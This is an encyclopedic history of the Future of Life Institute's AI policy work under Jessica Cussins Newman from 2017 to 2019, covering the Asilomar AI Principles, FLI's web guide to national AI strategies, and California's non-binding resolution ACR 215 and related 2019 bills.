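# The Future of Life Institute's first AI policy work under Jessica Cussins Newman, 2017–2019

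## The institute, its AI policy post and the Asilomar Principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, its president, founded it with several colleagues in 2014. From late 2017 to 2019, Jessica Cussins Newman, who then published as Jessica Cussins, led its efforts to influence the AI policies of governments and international bodies. This work included a web guide to the world's AI policies, a resolution in the California legislature, and contacts with officials in Washington, at the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries) and at the United Nations. Much of this work drew on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, which FLI had produced before she arrived.

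### A small organisation that mostly gave grants

Ariel Conn, a staff member who hosted FLI's podcast, usually told people who asked what the institute did that it tried to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), she described this as trying to "make sure that society doesn't accidentally kill itself with technology".

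Few people did this work. The Future of Life Institute's annual reports, *Making a Difference* (2017) and *Making a Difference* (2018), name the same core team of six: Conn, Tucker Davey, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry, David Stanley and Cussins. Volunteers did much of the translation and some of the research.

FLI spent $2 million in 2017, 61 percent of it on research grants, and $3 million in 2018, 75 percent of it on grants. The accounts divide the rest between outreach and education, AI conferences, nuclear safety projects and "project support", with no line for policy. The cost of Cussins Newman's post presumably falls under outreach or support, and so far as the accounts show, FLI's AI policy work consisted of one person's time. The closest thing to a policy budget was in the grants. In 2018 FLI awarded $2 million, donated by Elon Musk, to ten projects on the safety of artificial general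 intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. One of the two largest awards, $276,000, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for a programme on the governance of AI.

FLI's most visible advocacy in these years concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film that FLI made with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had about 60 million views by FLI's count. In 2018 Tegmark announced a pledge by companies and researchers not to build such weapons, and Conn spoke for the signatories at a UN meeting. Cussins wrote about the film for FLI's website, but others represented the campaign publicly.

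### The policy post

Cussins Newman came to AI from public policy and the social study of science. According to *Jessica Cussins Newman*, a biography on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), she earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Berkeley and a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She was a student fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2016–17, and had also done research for the Center for Genetics and Society, the Institute for the Future and a Harvard programme on science and technology in society.

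Every surviving biography of her from this period lists other affiliations alongside FLI. She was also a research fellow at the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and an adviser to The Future Society, another non-profit. A later biography, the OECD's *Jessica Cussins*, still lists the FLI post and adds that she led Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, a research hub on the global security effects of AI. Credit for a paper or talk from these years may therefore belong to Berkeley as much as to FLI.

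Some descriptions give Cussins Newman's title at FLI as "AI Policy Lead", but Stanford, the OECD and FLI's own newsletter all use "AI Policy Specialist", which is probably safer.

Cussins Newman's dates at FLI have to be partly inferred. An early record of her there is *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), a news item of 14 November 2017 about the *Slaughterbots* launch. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) does not list her among the nine local organisers or the attendees of the Asilomar conference, held ten months earlier, so she inherited the principles and had no visible part in writing them. *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) still called her FLI's AI Policy Specialist when listing an opinion piece she had written for *The Hill*. The year 2019, when Jared Brown arrived at FLI, therefore marks a change in the policy work and not her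 departure.

### How FLI made the principles

The conference took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. FLI had held a similar meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, which led to an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. This time it wanted a list of specific statements that researchers, social scientists and industry leaders could all accept. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure, which ran as follows:

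1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.

2. They looked for overlaps, simplified where they could, and boiled the list down to a draft set of principles.

3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, collected improvements and additional principles, and revised the draft substantially.

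4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised draft. They added several principles, reworded others, and in several cases left competing versions of the same one.

5. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version of every principle. Each of the 23 in the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex by one of the 146 attendees, gives a less solemn account. It describes a lunch session at which each table debated the wording of the principles, most of which struck the blogger as "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise, and others became emotionally invested in it. His own table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached agreement smoothly, but he heard that other tables nearly came to blows.

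The 90 percent threshold was demanding and later impressed people, although FLI had picked the participants. A proposal that a fifth of the participants disliked could not pass, however strongly the rest wanted it, so the procedure favoured wording that almost nobody would object to. That may explain both the consensus on the principles and the platitudes in them.

The principles were public by the end of January. On the 31st, CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose three co-founders had all spoken at the conference, reported that signatures were already coming in. By the end of the year, FLI counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signatories. Those who signed included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Musk. The page that carries the text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), now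 shows 5,720 signatures. An older tally on the same page gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so roughly two in three signatures then came from outside the field. Anyone can sign through a web form. The research leaders at DeepMind, Facebook, Apple or OpenAI whose endorsement FLI cited signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

### What the principles ask for

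FLI sorted the 23 principles into three groups. Principles 1 to 5, on research issues, deal with the aims, funding and culture of AI research. The largest group, 6 to 18, covers ethics and values, including safety, transparency, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five, on longer-term issues, concern AI systems much more capable than those of 2017. Seven of the 23 relate most directly to policy.

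Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". Of the principles, this comes closest to describing Cussins Newman's job, but it gives little detail. In *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical history, the Canadian academics Blue and Hogan (2024) ask what would make an exchange healthy and note that conflict also has a proper place in policymaking.

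Principle 5 says that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It addresses what people in the field call race dynamics. If two teams are equally close to building a very powerful system, and whoever finishes first gains a huge advantage, each has a reason to skip safety tests because the other may win while it is testing. Slate Star Codex reported that people at the conference who worked on this problem thought it pointed to a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. Principle 5 calls for neither and leaves the problem to the teams, which are the parties under pressure to cut corners.

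Under principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The word "verifiably" matters most to a regulator, because it implies that someone could check. But "where applicable and feasible" lets a developer answer that checking is not yet feasible, and for many machine-learning systems in 2017 that answer would have been fairly honest. Attendees repeatedly raised the difficulty of finding out why such systems made particular decisions.

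Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." FLI was campaigning for an international ban on these weapons in the same year, but the principle does not call for one. A government could accept it and keep developing the weapons, as long as it believed its own programme was not part of a race.

The last three are the most unusual. Under Principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a great deal of effort now. Principle 22 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design and its capabilities might grow very quickly. Systems built to do this, or to copy themselves,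 "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under Principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle does not specify who would judge whether a project met that condition.

### Did they have "real teeth"?

Tegmark considered the principles a clear advance on the 2015 letter, which he thought was vague about keeping AI beneficial. In FLI's annual report for 2017 he wrote that the new list "had real teeth" because it openly named superintelligence, existential risk and recursive self-improvement, and leading researchers had signed it anyway.

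This is mostly right on its own terms. The three subjects do appear in the text, and respectable researchers had been wary of them. In one of the best-received talks at Asilomar, about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, the speaker described a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret and then found that his professor was doing the same. Getting more than 1,200 AI researchers to sign a document that mentioned "superintelligence" was something of an achievement.

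Signing the Asilomar Principles did not necessarily mean agreeing with all of them. Principle 19 holds that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told FLI that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was "much more worried about job loss" and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, drew nearly the opposite lesson, reading the principle as support for assuming the worst case, as cryptographers do. FLI published both comments on the same page.

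Most people would take "teeth" to mean some way of making somebody comply, and in that sense the claim fails. Nineteen of the 23 principles use "should" and only three use "must". Those three are the principle on personal data and liberty, principle 21 on catastrophic risks, and principle 22 on self-improving systems. In 2017 there was little for anyone to comply with yet under the last two. None of the 23 sets a threshold or a deadline, names a body to monitor compliance, or attaches a consequence to a breach. FLI was more modest than Tegmark when it first presented the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) offered them as "material for vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals".

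In 1975 about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, had also met at Asilomar, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. As Blue and Hogan recount, the US National Institutes of Health turned those recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded the following year, so laboratories that wanted the money had to take them seriously. The AI principles had no funder or regulator to enforce them in 2017, and California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018 through a resolution that created no legal duties.

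Mittelstadt (2019) makes the general case in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then at least 84 initiatives had issued statements of AI ethics, and reviewers had found them converging on something like the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt objects that AI development lacks several things medicine has: a common aim, legal duties of care to patients, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can hold practitioners to account. Without these, he argues, agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement. Weld and Yampolskiy are a small example of this.

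The principles could still be useful to someone working on policy. They were easy to endorse because they bound nobody, and their famous signatories made them easy to present to legislators.

### Who had a say

The process drew objections almost at once. On 1 February 2017 *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline called for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI rather than a settlement among experts. FLI's annual report later linked to the article as an example of press coverage.

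On the same day, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard explained why he would not sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected mainly that no principle requires developers to tell the public what their advanced systems are for and how they work. Principles 7 and 8 ask for explanations only when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. Without such disclosure, he argued, people would have to "trust technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly, for instance when the "human values" of different people conflict. He also thought principle 18 too narrow, since races to use AI for economic or political advantage could do great damage without any weapons. Hibbard had a grievance, since he had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, but his argument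 does not depend on it, and the omission is plain from the text of the principles.

Blue and Hogan make the democratic criticism more strongly. In their account, FLI repeated the main fault of the 1975 model, which let the people developing a technology define its problems and left the public to receive the answers. They add that the 1975 organisers were publicly funded scientists, whereas many of those at Asilomar in 2017 had money at stake in AI. Musk helped to pay for the conference, spoke on its superintelligence panel and signed the principles. Their paper wrongly puts attendance at over 1,000, when FLI recorded 146. It also understates how mixed the attendees were. It lists Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI industry, as absent, but Conn names her in the group photograph, along with Kate Crawford, who also spoke on the panel about AI and law.

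Attendance was still by invitation, and the Future of Life Institute's undated page *Asilomar AI Principles* defends its "invite-only" conferences as a way to improve common understanding. The attendees were mostly American and European. Slate Star Codex noted that they lacked contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, an awkward gap for a group worried about an international race, and asked readers for introductions.

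FLI invited public comments on a page titled *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, which linked to articles on individual principles and interviews with researchers. Moderators would reject posts that were rude or off topic, or that did not address the subject "in a scientific and rational manner", a condition that suits some kinds of objection better than others. In November 2017 Conn also hosted a podcast episode with Andrew Maynard, who had been at Asilomar, and Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London. Neither discussed the principles by name, but Stilgoe argued that scientists who gather to assess risks tend to frame them as problems for scientists to solve, and both wanted a wider public to have a say before the important choices were made. FLI invited comments only after the vote at Asilomar, and its discussion rules included no procedure for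 changing a principle in response to a comment.

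## The web guide to the world's AI policies

In 2017, Canada published the first national AI strategy, a government document setting out its aims, spending and rules for AI. By December 2020, more than 30 other countries and regions had published their own, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford. In a later FLI post, *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, Yelizarova (2022) dates the start of the rush to 2018. Many of these strategies ran to dozens or hundreds of pages.

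At first, few places collected the world's AI policies. The Law Library of Congress produced a survey of AI regulation around the world in January 2019, but in July Price (2019) noted in *Report From the Law Library of Congress* that it had only recently gone online. The OECD opened its database of AI policies in 2020. FLI's AI policy resource, a set of web pages for what its annual report called "decision makers", was online by the summer of 2018.

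### What the guide contained

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2018 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Cussins Newman called the guide a "living resource document" that she updated as policies appeared, and "more of an empirical exercise" than a set of proposals. The guide had three parts.

The first was a map of national and international strategies, covering 27 countries and six international initiatives. It showed how each government or institution framed the challenges of AI and what it planned to do about them. The 27 countries probably did not all have finished strategies. Cussins Newman said that most countries had strategies or frameworks but no concrete policies yet, and some had less than that. In August 2018 the United States had no national strategy, only what she saw as the beginnings of one.

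France's AI strategy, which President Emmanuel Macron presented in March 2018, was one of the fullest at the time and is a good example of what there was to map. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, the government would invest €1.5 billion in AI by the end of its five-year term, including €700 million for research. It would create a network of four or five research institutes, open up data in sectors such as healthcare, support domestic "AI champions" with money and favourable rules, and regulate for ethics. The plan drew heavily on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who recommended concentrating on healthcare, transport, the environment and defence. Cussins Newman noticed that the French had spent a year on the strategy and held hundreds of interviews, and that the report discussed ecology and transparency.

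In August 2018, the second part of the guide listed 14 policy challenges, including technological unemployment, privacy, and "computational propaganda", the use of automated accounts and targeted messages to manipulate politics. Each challenge linked to principles and recommendations that others had published, so an official worried about surveillance, for instance, could see what specialists were proposing.

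FLI has since revised the list. In its present form Davey (2018), in *AI Policy Challenges*, sets out ten areas:

1. global governance and international cooperation
2. beneficial research and development
3. the workforce
4. accountability, transparency and explainability
5. surveillance, privacy and civil liberties
6. fairness, ethics and human rights
7. manipulation
8. health
9. national security
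10. AGI and superintelligence

Most of the entries concern AI that already existed in 2018. The fairness entry explains that algorithms can reproduce social biases because developers train them on data that contain those biases, and the workforce entry covers retraining, universal basic income and a "robot tax". AGI comes last and gets one paragraph, not much longer than the one on health. Long-term safety also comes up earlier, in the research and development entry, which introduces the "control problem" of how people could keep control of a very capable AI system, and in the cooperation entry, which warns about race dynamics. An official reading about jobs or bias would therefore also come across long-term safety, FLI's main concern, as one item on an ordinary policy agenda.

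That was a sensible way to introduce the subject to people who might have found talk of extinction odd. Davey also argues that the two kinds of problem belong together because AGI would raise all the challenges of narrower AI and add its own, such as containment. But the list doesn't help anyone choose between the ten items, because it presents all of them as priorities for policymakers. It also includes the claim that "key strategists, AI researchers, and business leaders" see advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to human survival, without mentioning the many researchers who disagreed.

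The third part was a reading list of dozens of papers, reports and articles in seven categories. Some were general overviews of AI policy, and others dealt with security and existential risk. An online bibliography credits the list to Cussins Newman under the title *Summaries of AI policy resources* (Cussins, 2020). *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) credited the whole guide to her, but the page on challenges carries the byline of her colleague Tucker Davey, who presumably wrote or edited some of it.

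### How Cussins Newman compared countries

The other guest on the August podcast was Allan Dafoe, who directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had just won one of FLI's largest grants. Conn, the host, asked which national programmes were most interesting, and Cussins Newman answered by contrasting the United States with France.

President Trump had signed the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act the week before. The act created a 15-member national security commission on AI. The Department of Defense also had a new joint AI centre, which would work on an ethical framework for military uses. For consumer technology, the administration's priority was to remove regulatory barriers. She described France as wanting the state to lead and pushing back against company control of data.

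The contrast was real, but she overstated it slightly. She was comparing a civilian strategy with a defence statute, which would have differed in tone whatever their governments believed. Under its plan, France also aimed to become a global leader in AI and build up national champions, and Villani had put defence among his four sectors.

She was more interested in how a government arrived at its policy than in how much it spent. She said that officials should not assume the public will trust their approach, and that France's long consultation was worth copying because it won support from both industry and the people the policy would affect. Dafoe made a more economic argument for earning the public's trust. He said that AI companies depend on users who are willing to share data, and that a public that distrusts them may demand strict and inefficient regulation.

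Conn asked whether a loss of trust could stop AI development. Neither guest thought so, but Cussins Newman argued that pressure could redirect it. She cited Google, where employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US military. The company then published ethical principles for AI and said that it would not renew the contract or pursue autonomous weapons. This is better evidence that scarce engineers have power than that the general public does.

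She also said that norms were only a first step, and that someone had to monitor them to keep them from "disappearing into the ether". She gave the Asilomar AI Principles as an example of norms developed through consultation, though FLI had chosen whom to consult.

The two guests disagreed mildly about whether AI was moving too fast for governments. Dafoe called this a very hard question and suggested matching the level of regulation to how far the harm spread. Towns could experiment with rules for local effects, while effects that crossed borders would need international agreement. Cussins Newman questioned the premise. She said the people and institutions that build AI make political and ethical choices from the start of the design, so policy does not have to come afterwards. She added that governments also influence the technology through the research they fund and the standards they set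 when they buy AI systems. If she was right about this, a guide that covered only laws would have missed much of what governments were doing.

### The dangers of an AI race

Dafoe thought race dynamics extended well beyond rival AI teams. Researchers fear losing a publication, companies fear losing a market, and countries fear falling behind militarily, and they may sacrifice privacy as well as safety to get ahead. A carmaker that rushes a self-driving car to market may cause separate fatal accidents, but if an attacker could hack all the cars at once, the company might have created "a new weapon of mass destruction". People might not even know what risks they were taking when they connected opaque AI systems to power grids and financial markets. He thought everybody would probably do better to slow down but expected that they would not, and he called this the most important issue to work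 on over the coming decades.

Cussins Newman gave evidence that states were already talking this way. Vladimir Putin had told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, China planned to lead by 2030, and Trump and the British government had stated similar ambitions. All of them were competing for a small pool of researchers. But she was more hopeful than Dafoe. She argued that the need for cooperation and stronger safety controls would grow as AI became more general, and she saw early signs of cooperation in a declaration by 25 European countries and in a common vision for AI the G7 had agreed at Charlevoix, Canada. She acknowledged that the G7 text was "not regulatory". Her argument gives states a reason to cooperate, but Dafoe's point was that states in a race may not act on such a reason.

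She hoped the guide would encourage transparency and collaboration between governments, and it might have helped a little. But many of the strategies on the map were bids for national advantage, and an official could just as easily have used the map to see which rivals were ahead.

### From reading to topic modelling

To compile the guide, someone had to find each document, read it and compare it with the others. One person could manage that for 27 countries in 2018, but governments kept publishing new documents. In 2022, Yelizarova described FLI's manual comparisons as time-consuming and added that "often, we do not want to wait".

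FLI turned to the National AI Strategies Radar, a tool from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). PwC's *Policy Making & National AI Strategies* presents the tool as a way to follow what different countries recommend, and warns that a country without a coherent strategy could put future generations at a competitive disadvantage. PwC was thus encouraging businesses and governments to join the competition that worried FLI, although both organizations wanted the same documents sorted.

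The radar uses topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together across a large collection of documents and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates which topics each document or paragraph contains. People inspect the groups and name them.

An early version appeared in the AI Index's 2019 report, with data from that August. Academic partnership came up in 94 percent of the strategy documents, AI research and development in 48 percent, AI governance in about 42 percent, and consumer protection and fairness in only 2 percent. The report gives the number of documents as 37 in the text and 48 on the chart. The percentages fit 48 better, since one document is about 2 percent of 48 but nearly 3 percent of 37.

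The radar showed consumer protection and fairness in perhaps one document. It is hard to believe that only one government had written about fairness by 2019, and the result probably reflects how the model grouped words more than what governments cared about. Fewer than half of the documents registered as covering research and development, which is also rather surprising. PwC could analyse only texts in English or in English translation, and was still looking for strategies from Latin America, Africa and Central Asia.

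That first version of the tool, which replaced Cussins Newman's slower method, took documents from all over the web, including FLI's own pages, so it included some that she had collected. For the later version, PwC and FLI drew on the OECD's database, and FLI's staff supplied documents that were missing from it. In *Global AI Policy*, Yelizarova (2022) added the resulting dashboard to the guide as a fourth part on 16 December 2022. Users could sort documents by country, year and topic. FLI had downloaded the documents in February, so the collection was ten months out of date when the dashboard launched. FLI planned to update it every quarter.

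Yelizarova said that the tool gave only a "surface level understanding", still worked only in English, and was meant to help people decide what to read properly. A topic model can show that a strategy mentions ethics, but not easily whether the government plans to act on it, or whether it expects the state or companies to take the lead. Cussins Newman had identified that last difference between France and the United States.

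### The OECD's repository

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory with a database of policies and promised to cooperate with the European Commission, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. The database has since grown far beyond what FLI could have maintained by hand. *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), the page for the older database, reports over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. The OECD has now replaced that database with a Policy Navigator, which covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

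These totals are not directly comparable with FLI's count of 27 countries, because the OECD counts individual policies and one country may have dozens. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists a municipal ordinance from Escobar as well as the national strategy that Canada launched in June 2026.

The larger difference is that governments supply the OECD with their own policies through national contact points, whereas FLI had to find them itself. The OECD's entries are also standardised, so readers can filter for, say, binding rules. An entry for a *Blockchain and AI Task Force* has fields for the responsible organisation, the type of initiative, its status and starting year, whether it is binding, the sectors it targets and the OECD principles it relates to. The drawback of self-reporting is that governments have little reason to point out that a strategy has no budget or that nobody has carried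 it out, though an independent reader could do so, at least in principle.

FLI seems to have accepted that the OECD had taken over the job. *AI Policy Resources* (Jones, 2023), FLI's current reading list, consists mostly of databases and trackers that other organisations maintain, and the OECD's comes first.

### Who used the guide

There is little evidence of who used the guide. The best comes from the AI Index, whose 2019 report named FLI as one of several groups tracking national strategies, alongside a project involving a UN research institute on crime and justice. ailab.world's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* lists FLI's pages among good online references, below the OECD's. Dafoe recommended the guide on the podcast, but he was FLI's guest and one of its grantees.

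The Future of Life Institute published no readership figure for the policy guide. Its annual report for 2018 counts well over a million visitors to the website, of whom around three-quarters of a million read a single introductory page on the benefits and risks of AI, and describes the guide in one paragraph. Other people who compiled lists of AI strategies clearly knew about the guide, and PwC took material from it. It is unknown whether the officials for whom Cussins Newman wrote the guide ever used it to make a decision.

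## California's endorsement of the principles, ACR 215

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), which the Assembly adopted in June 2018 and the Senate adopted on 30 August. A concurrent resolution expresses the view of both houses. It does not go to the governor and creates no legal duties, though FLI sometimes described ACR 215 as a law. The resolution was FLI's most visible success with a legislature in these years.

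### Kiley's reasons

The resolution's author was Kevin Kiley, a Republican from Granite Bay, near Sacramento, who had entered the Assembly in 2016. He was vice-chair of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which held a joint hearing titled *Identifying the promises and challenges of artificial intelligence* on 6 March 2018. The Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews how California's government works, had begun its own study of AI in January. By the time Kiley introduced ACR 215, a month after the hearing, his colleagues had already begun to take an interest in the subject.

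The Future of Life Institute wrote in its annual report for 2018 that it had worked with Kiley to develop the measure. It is unclear who approached whom. The principles make up most of the text, so there was little to draft.

Nick-Kearney reported Kiley's reasons for the resolution in *Kiley*, an article for the government-technology news site Techwire. Kiley had seen the legislature consider AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way", and he expected the technology to disrupt almost every area of policy. He noted that the principles call for dialogue with legislators, and said he was using the resolution to begin one and "put some of these issues on people's radar". He also pointed to the principles' famous signatories. At that stage two organisations backed the measure: FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI.

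### Five months in the legislature

LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018), a page on a site that tracks legislation, gives the full history.

| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces the resolution | None |
| 19 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 |
| 25 June | Assembly floor | Adopted, no count given |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting |
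| 30 August | Senate floor | 39–0, one not voting |
| 7 September | Filing with the Secretary of State, as Resolution Chapter 206 | None |

Seven Democrats and three Republicans voted for the resolution in the Assembly committee, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018). In the Senate committee, three Democrats and two Republicans voted for it, and Open States' *Vote on ACR 215* (2018) lists two more Democrats, Henry Stern and Robert Hertzberg, as not voting. The full Assembly probably used a voice vote, which would explain the missing count. Nobody voted against the resolution in any recorded vote.

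Kiley and his 72 co-authors comprised 51 Democrats and 22 Republicans. LegiScan counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent, but its labels date from after the vote. It lists Chad Mayes as an independent and Brian Maienschein as a Democrat, though both were still Republicans in 2018. It also lists five of the 73 as senators, though all five were in the Assembly at the time. One of them, Brian Dahle, joined the Senate only in June 2019, after beating Kiley in a special election.

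About nine in ten members of the 80-seat Assembly put their names to the resolution. Many presumably did so on 25 June, the day of the floor vote, when the clerks revised the list of co-authors and signing on took very little effort.

The legislature spent only about an hour on the resolution and its 23 principles, according to the figures in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018). It lists 20 minutes in the Assembly committee, six on the Assembly floor, 31 in the Senate committee and five on the Senate floor. The committee figures may include time on other measures.

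### Cussins Newman in Sacramento

In FLI's August newsletter, Kumar wrote that Cussins Newman had testified for FLI at a state Senate committee hearing in Sacramento, but did not name the committee or the bill. This was almost certainly the Judiciary Committee's hearing on ACR 215 on 14 August. CalMatters lists no other Senate committee hearing on the resolution, the month matches, and the resolution was the newsletter's main story. The committee also covers privacy and consumer protection, which helps explain why it heard the resolution.

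FLI did not report what she told the senators. Kiley later named Bill Monning, John Moorlach and Hannah-Beth Jackson as receptive to the principles. All three senators sat on the Judiciary Committee and voted yes, and Moorlach presented the resolution on the Senate floor. The hearing therefore seems to have gone well, although it is impossible to tell how much her testimony contributed.

FLI announced the vote the next day in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), where Cussins Newman said that "new norms are needed for AI that counteract dangerous race dynamics" and put trust, security and the common good at the centre. She argued that California's support helped to establish a framework of values that policymakers and AI researchers could share, and she encouraged other governments to endorse the principles.

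California was a good place to make this argument, since Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI all had their headquarters there. But Kiley gave a different reason in the same announcement, saying the endorsement would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI while spreading its benefits widely. In November the Little Hoover Commission went further and warned that the state could be left behind in a "race for AI superiority where only the winner takes all". Legislators could support the principles whether they wanted to slow a race or win one.

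### What the text does

The final text, the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), opens with three clauses on the progress and promise of AI and two on the Asilomar meeting. It then reprints all 23 principles, including those on catastrophic and existential risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence. Another clause states that more than 1,200 of "the world's leading AI researchers" had endorsed them. This overstates the signatories' standing, since FLI's count covered any AI or robotics researcher who had signed.

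The resolution has two operative clauses. In the first, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and making policy about it. The second directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author, which is the only instruction in the document. The resolution creates no agency, provides no money and imposes no requirements on any company or other official. The legislature's lawyers marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee.

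Probably few legislatures have formally supported the view that existential risks from AI require planning in proportion to their expected impact. FLI got that wording through both houses unchanged. The wording didn't require anyone to do any planning, and it might not have passed unchanged if it had.

### Was it a "new law"?

When FLI announced ACR 215 in August, it correctly wrote that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". In its annual report, published the following February, it wrongly called the resolution "the new law (ACR 215)". An innocent explanation is possible, since the official citation, "Res. Chapter 206, Statutes of 2018", looks like the citation of a statute, but FLI had already described the measure correctly.

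The annual report also presents ACR 215 as a sign that FLI's work was starting to become legislation "both nationally and internationally". The international example was a European Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons, which, like ACR 215, was not binding. FLI's statement that "the State of California" had endorsed the principles is also imprecise, because only the legislature had.

FLI overstated the resolution's legal effect, but its other headline figure, unanimous support from "39 CA reps", considerably understated how many politicians had backed it. That figure was the Senate's floor vote and left out the Assembly, where Kiley and his co-authors numbered 73. None of the 73 was a senator, so at least 112 of California's 120 legislators had either voted for the resolution on the Senate floor or put their names to it.

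### The value of a free endorsement

The best argument for the resolution is that it got politicians of both parties to agree on something about AI before the subject became contentious. Legislators could then cite the principles as existing policy in a later bill instead of defending them from scratch. Some legislators and their staff also had to read about existential risk and superintelligence in an official document, perhaps for the first time, which was roughly what Kiley had said he wanted.

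However, legislators adopt a great many resolutions. The Assembly Rules Committee's (2018) agenda for 24 August 2018 included resolutions on Diaper Need Awareness Week, the National Day of the Cowboy and Chiari Malformation Awareness Month. ACR 215 did get more scrutiny than a commemorative day would, with a hearing before a policy committee in each house. But supporting it required no money and did not limit what legislators could do later, and opponents would have had to explain why they objected to beneficial AI.

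Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that legislators held the views they had endorsed. Better evidence is how they handled several AI bills in 2019 that carried duties and costs.

### The bills of 2019

Kiley was optimistic after his re-election in November 2018. According to Techwire's *Kiley* (2018), he said the legislature would look at how to "build on" the resolution, which the Little Hoover Commission had mentioned in its new report on AI. He also said the three receptive senators "would make good partners". Three later bills relate to the resolution or to FLI.

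AB 976, by the Democrat Ed Chau with Kiley among its co-authors, would have created an eight-member commission to advise on the use of AI in state services. The idea came from the Little Hoover Commission, which was the only registered supporter besides FLI when the privacy committee heard the bill in March. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 976* (2019), FLI liked the inclusion of outside experts and the plan to test AI in monitored pilot projects first, so that the state could limit any unexpected harm. FLI also suggested that the new commission might develop minimum standards for the state's own use of AI, covering accountability, safety and security, privacy, and effects such as job losses and discrimination. The committee's staff did not name the person who wrote FLI's letter.

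Kiley's own bill, AB 459, would have required AB 976's commission to recommend those standards by November 2020. He called ACR 215 "only the first step". The bill was much more specific than any of the 23 principles. The standards would have had to cover, among other things:

- human responsibility for the effects of AI tools
- a way to appeal against decisions that AI tools made
- records of the government's use of AI
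- measurement of how reliable the tools were

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 459* (2019) summarised FLI's suggestion and added, "That is precisely what this bill does." The bill's four headings match FLI's letter so closely that FLI and Kiley's office had probably been in touch, although either could have written the list first. Kiley amended AB 459 on 25 March, the day before the hearing on AB 976, to include the standards.

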